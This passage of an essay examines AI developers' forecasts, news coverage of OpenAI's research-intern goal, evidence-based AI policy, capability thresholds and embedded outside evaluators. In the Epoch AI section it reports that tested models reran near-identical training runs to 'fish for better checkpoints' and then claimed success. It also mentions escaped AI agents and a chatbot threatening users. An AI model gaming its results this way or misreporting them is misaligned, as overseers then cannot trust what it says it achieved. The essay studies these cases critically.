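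Some warnings are meant to prevent what they describe. Amodei writes that he spoke about job losses so that governments and companies could prepare. If they prepared and the losses never came, his warning would count as a mistake in a track record even though it was useful. But such preparation cannot explain the low unemployment of 2026, because measures he recommends, such as insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, were still proposals.

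A developer's forecasts are not independent of one another. Predictions that AI will complete longer tasks, make scientific discoveries and write code all depend on models continuing to improve quickly. If they do, many of these predictions will come true together, so a forecaster with ten successes may have been right only about the pace of improvement.

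## How journalists and policymakers should treat developers' projections

Most people learn about a developer's projection from the news, which often changes the wording, and governments may have to act on it years before anyone can tell whether it was right. Journalists can at least report the projection in a form that can be checked later. Policymakers also have to decide how much to discount it, and whether to act on a warning that has no track record yet.

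### What studies of AI coverage have found

AI companies supply much of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, 2018) analyzed 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. These figures suggest that companies largely decided what journalists wrote about and when. They do not show that the reporting was bad, since a product launch is a proper subject for a news story. The study predates ChatGPT, so the shares may have changed.

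Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the wording of more than 50 articles for their checklist *Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism* (2022). Several of the pitfalls concern projections: treating company spokespeople as neutral experts, repeating terms from press releases, and predicting progress without evidence. Another is mentioning a system's limitations only as the opinion of "skeptics", which makes a known fact look like one side of a debate. The checklist does not measure how common each fault is.

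Quoting academics instead of companies is only a partial remedy. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that some researchers spread hype themselves by crediting AI systems with general reasoning or even sentience without good evidence. Careful research can also turn into hype as other people pass it on. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" of the length of tasks AI can finish.

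Journalists can rarely test a company's claims by themselves, but others sometimes do. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used Google's claim about its agents to argue for independent evaluation.

### Six steps for reporting a projection

1. Record the exact words and the date, including any "could" or "plausible", and whether the speaker presented a goal or a forecast.
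2. Split the claim into capability, adoption and effect, and report which of these the evidence concerns.
3. Ask how the outcome would come about, and what result by what date would show that the speaker was wrong.
4. Put a base rate and an independent forecast next to the claim.
5. State what the speaker stands to gain and how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out.
6. Return to the claim when it falls due, and judge it by the words from the first step.

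A short news story has no room for all six steps. The first is the one to keep, because the last is impossible without it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's plan to automate its own research is a good test of this procedure because one of its two deadlines has passed. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026), reprinted from Engadget, gives the quotation. In a written summary of the livestream, Altman called both targets internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

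Much of this caution disappeared in the coverage. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) changed "plausible" to "will have" in its headline, though the article itself describes OpenAI as "tracking toward" the goals. The Information called the same plan a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Readers of these accounts could not tell whether failing to produce an intern by September 2026 would mean that OpenAI had made a wrong prediction or only missed a goal.

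Later accounts also described the intern as more capable than the original projection had. Six months before the deadline, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described a system that would tackle research problems independently from start to finish. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* predicted that it would run experiments on its own and make small scientific discoveries.

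On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. S5 Labs had described a much more capable system. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged whether it had met the goal.

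Other outlets varied in how they presented the announcement. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* attributed the claim to the company, while the headline of *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) presented it as fact. *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) appeared under a headline about "menial tasks", which understates work that takes a skilled researcher days. Altman also dropped a qualification three weeks later, when he told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

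Most of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Like lines of code, these figures are easy to collect but are weak evidence of research progress, as OpenAI acknowledges.

The success rate on real tasks is better evidence. OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes, left out the uncertain ones, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

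Outside evidence supports the modest definition, but not the claim that a system can be left alone with a job. In METR's November tests, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, though only half the time and on tasks with checkable answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

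OpenAI therefore probably met its first goal as the company defined it in September, but not as S5 Labs had described it. A journalist could have accurately reported in one sentence that OpenAI considers its goal met, by its own definition and measurements, for well-defined tasks that people direct.

### The automated researcher due in March 2028

The second goal is harder because the researcher is meant to work autonomously, while the intern works under human direction. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes Pachocki's definition of the 2028 researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

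A journalist can split this claim into parts using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI already automates it. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. OpenAI used the same groups to classify its agents' work. It found that work in all six increased during 2026, but writing code was the largest group at the start of the year and deciding what to work on remained tiny.

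The proposed mechanism is that agents take over more of these groups as models improve. Two limits could slow this down. As agents speed up some tasks, the remaining ones take a larger share of researchers' time, and experiments still need computing power. OpenAI itself mentions both limits.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could carry out the whole research process. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access,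 and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that fell outside the task's rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Journalists therefore have reason to ask who checked an AI system's research before they report its findings.

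Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still did not fully match it, which suggests they have trouble both having ideas and carrying them out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar limits in two case studies, in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

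These tests show that the 2028 goal was still some way off in 2026, but they are a weaker guide to what models will be able to do in 2028. Epoch AI compared the models with a single paper, which people know about because its method worked. Most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

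March 2028 does not look unreasonably early compared with independent forecasts. "AI 2027" forecasts AI that can replace a company's researchers in 2027, and Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's data, considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. FutureSearch is more cautious about a related event, giving a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that a model has crossed one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. That also depends on what the company chooses to report. These forecasts draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

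OpenAI had a clear interest in announcing ambitious goals. On the day of the livestream, it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the goals together with OpenAI's plans for $1.4 trillion of computing. But OpenAI's forecasts of capability have a better record than its forecasts of social effects.

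A journalist can write down now what to check in March 2028: whether a system has completed a large project without people choosing the question or correcting its course, whether researchers outside OpenAI accept the result without knowing who produced it, and whether the system can match human methods published after its training ended. If OpenAI announces success for a system that still needs human direction, it will have met an easier goal than the one Pachocki described.

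### Discounting promoters' forecasts

Governments have a tested way of handling promoters who promise too much. In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials, in its Green Book manual for appraising public spending, to correct for optimism bias by adding a percentage to a project's estimated cost and duration. The percentages came from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects.

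| Type of project | Addition to duration | Addition to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10–54% | 10–200% |

Officials start with the higher figure. They reduce it only if the project's managers can give evidence that they have dealt with known causes of overruns, such as a weak business case. Suppose a department expects a new computer system to cost £100 million. Officials add 200%, which makes the starting budget £300 million. If the managers have dealt with causes that account for 40% of the usual overrun, the addition falls to 120% and the budget to £220 million.

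To build a similar table for AI, somebody would have to record developers' projections as they make them, then measure how long each took to come true. Dividing the actual time by the projected time gives a ratio that an official can apply to the next projection. Amodei, for example, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, but after 14 months the share at Anthropic was only a little above 80%. Even on a charitable reading, the ratio is at least 14/6, or 2.3. For OpenAI's projection of an intern, the ratio is about 1 by the company's own definition.

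Two examples are far too few for the table. It would also need separate rows for capability, adoption and effect, because developers have been too cautious about capability as well as too optimistic. For capability, a wider range may therefore work better than a discount. The analyst would also have to include projections that are late and still unfulfilled, because leaving them out until they come true would make delays look shorter than they are. It would also be harder to agree on when a projection came true than on when a bridge was completed, because people still dispute what "90% of code" meant.

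If there were a record of how developers' past projections turned out, the right figure to take from it would depend on the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of adoption projections came true by the promised date, half within twice the promised time, and four-fifths within four times the promised time. If a company now promises something within 12 months, a finance ministry that wants to spend the expected tax revenue should plan for 48 months, while an agency that needs safeguards in place beforehand should be ready within 12. They would plan for different dates even though they use the same record and consider the company equally honest.

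Developers might also respond to the discount by shortening their projections, since a company that knows officials will double its projected timelines has a reason to halve them. Lucas's criticism of economic models applies here, so officials would have to keep updating the table. Flyvbjerg's penalties for misleading forecasts would address the incentive more directly.

### Acting before there is a record

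This kind of adjustment needs past cases, which the most serious warnings lack. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a fast-moving technology may cause harm before they are ready, and some harms may by then be impossible to prevent.

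In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Critics of the bill had similarly argued that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that demands for evidence can prevent people from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and unprecedented ones leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded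 in 1986. Laplace's rule of succession would still have given a one in eleven chance of failure on the tenth flight, so the record justified much less confidence than engineers drew from it.

Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They criticize a 2024 article in favor of evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they don't refute the article. People remember the tobacco and fossil fuel examples because delay turned out badly, which is the same weakness the European Environment Agency's case studies have.

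More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

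They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one. They answer the objection that the paperwork is a burden by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of it voluntarily. They also address the objection that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, which they say would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

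Both replies are reasonable, though the first is less convincing for smaller companies that have made no promises. A larger problem is that process rules do not stop anything, so if a dangerous system arrives while regulators are still collecting reports, they will face the same dilemma as before.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Besides observed harms, it would accept as evidence comparisons with past cases, modeling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The approach therefore accepts evidence about mechanisms as well as track records. To check companies' claims, the report proposed outside evaluations, legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers,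 and a system for reporting harmful incidents. California adopted part of this in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

Bommasani also wrote the November 2026 essay with Kapoor and Narayanan, and it shows how much closer the two sides' views have become. Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected using extinction probabilities in policy. Kapoor and colleagues now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test regularly for early signs of it. But they still do not want policy to depend on a forecast. They would put more effort into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm whether or not developers make their models safe.

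Resilience is attractive because it helps against many dangers at once. Software that resists hackers, for example, is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI agent. Resilience is less convincing to someone who expects AI to take control of the defenses too. So the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether governments should restrict development before tests give a warning or only afterwards.

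### Rules that take effect at a measured threshold

One compromise is to decide in advance which measurements will trigger which rules. People who disagree about the future can accept such a rule because its main costs arise only if the threshold is reached. Suppose a restriction would cost developers $1 billion once AI can do most AI research. Someone who sees a 5% chance of that by 2028 expects a cost of $50 million, which is cheap insurance. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects a cost of $600 million, but also expects much more danger.

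The simplest thresholds count the computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Computing is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake means only that a company does unnecessary paperwork. They would want much more careful analysis before a government used one to ban a model.

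Thresholds based on what a model can do track the danger more closely, but people have to agree on whether a model has crossed them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports the criticism that companies' safety policies are too vague for outsiders to verify. It cites British government advice that thresholds should rest on observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 0% on having outsiders verify that its safeguards meet its threshold.

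Current measurements often cannot meet the British standard. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a rule had covered models with time horizons of at least 16 hours, nobody could have said whether it applied to that model. Regulators would also care more about high reliability than about a 50% success rate, and high reliability is harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

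Regulatory thresholds also need a safety margin because progress is fast. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If regulators test models every six months, a model could fall just short of a threshold at one test and have a successor at about 3.2 times the threshold by the next (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). A rule meant to take effect before models reach a dangerous level would therefore need a threshold at about a third of that level.

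A threshold for one model can also push work toward others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power it gave to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of that decline. These figures imply that total computing in these experiments fell by only about 2%. That may be a success if the aim is to contain one dangerous model, but a rule meant to slow AI research would have to cover the company's total computing.

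### Evaluators inside the companies

It also matters who takes the measurements, because companies have reasons to find that they are still below a threshold. Outside reviewers can expose weak arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

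In late 2026, companies went further in giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope.

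METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is an early example of what such access can reveal. METR saw data on training runs, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Its finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed changed outsiders' minds. Davidson, whose 2021 model gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized. He now expects full automation sooner. The inside evidence was weaker on whether progress would then keep accelerating, and he was less sure of this because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

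*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration." But METR estimates the speedup at between 1.3 and 3 times. If a law applied once progress had doubled in speed, a company and its regulator could cite this same assessment to reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applied.

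Readers cannot settle such a dispute because they cannot see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if speed is the danger. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence.

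One of Casper and colleagues' 15 measures would reduce this problem by giving the public a redacted version of such documents and the authorities a full one. The authorities would also need the power to act. Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff are there by agreement with the company, and their only power is to publish what they find.
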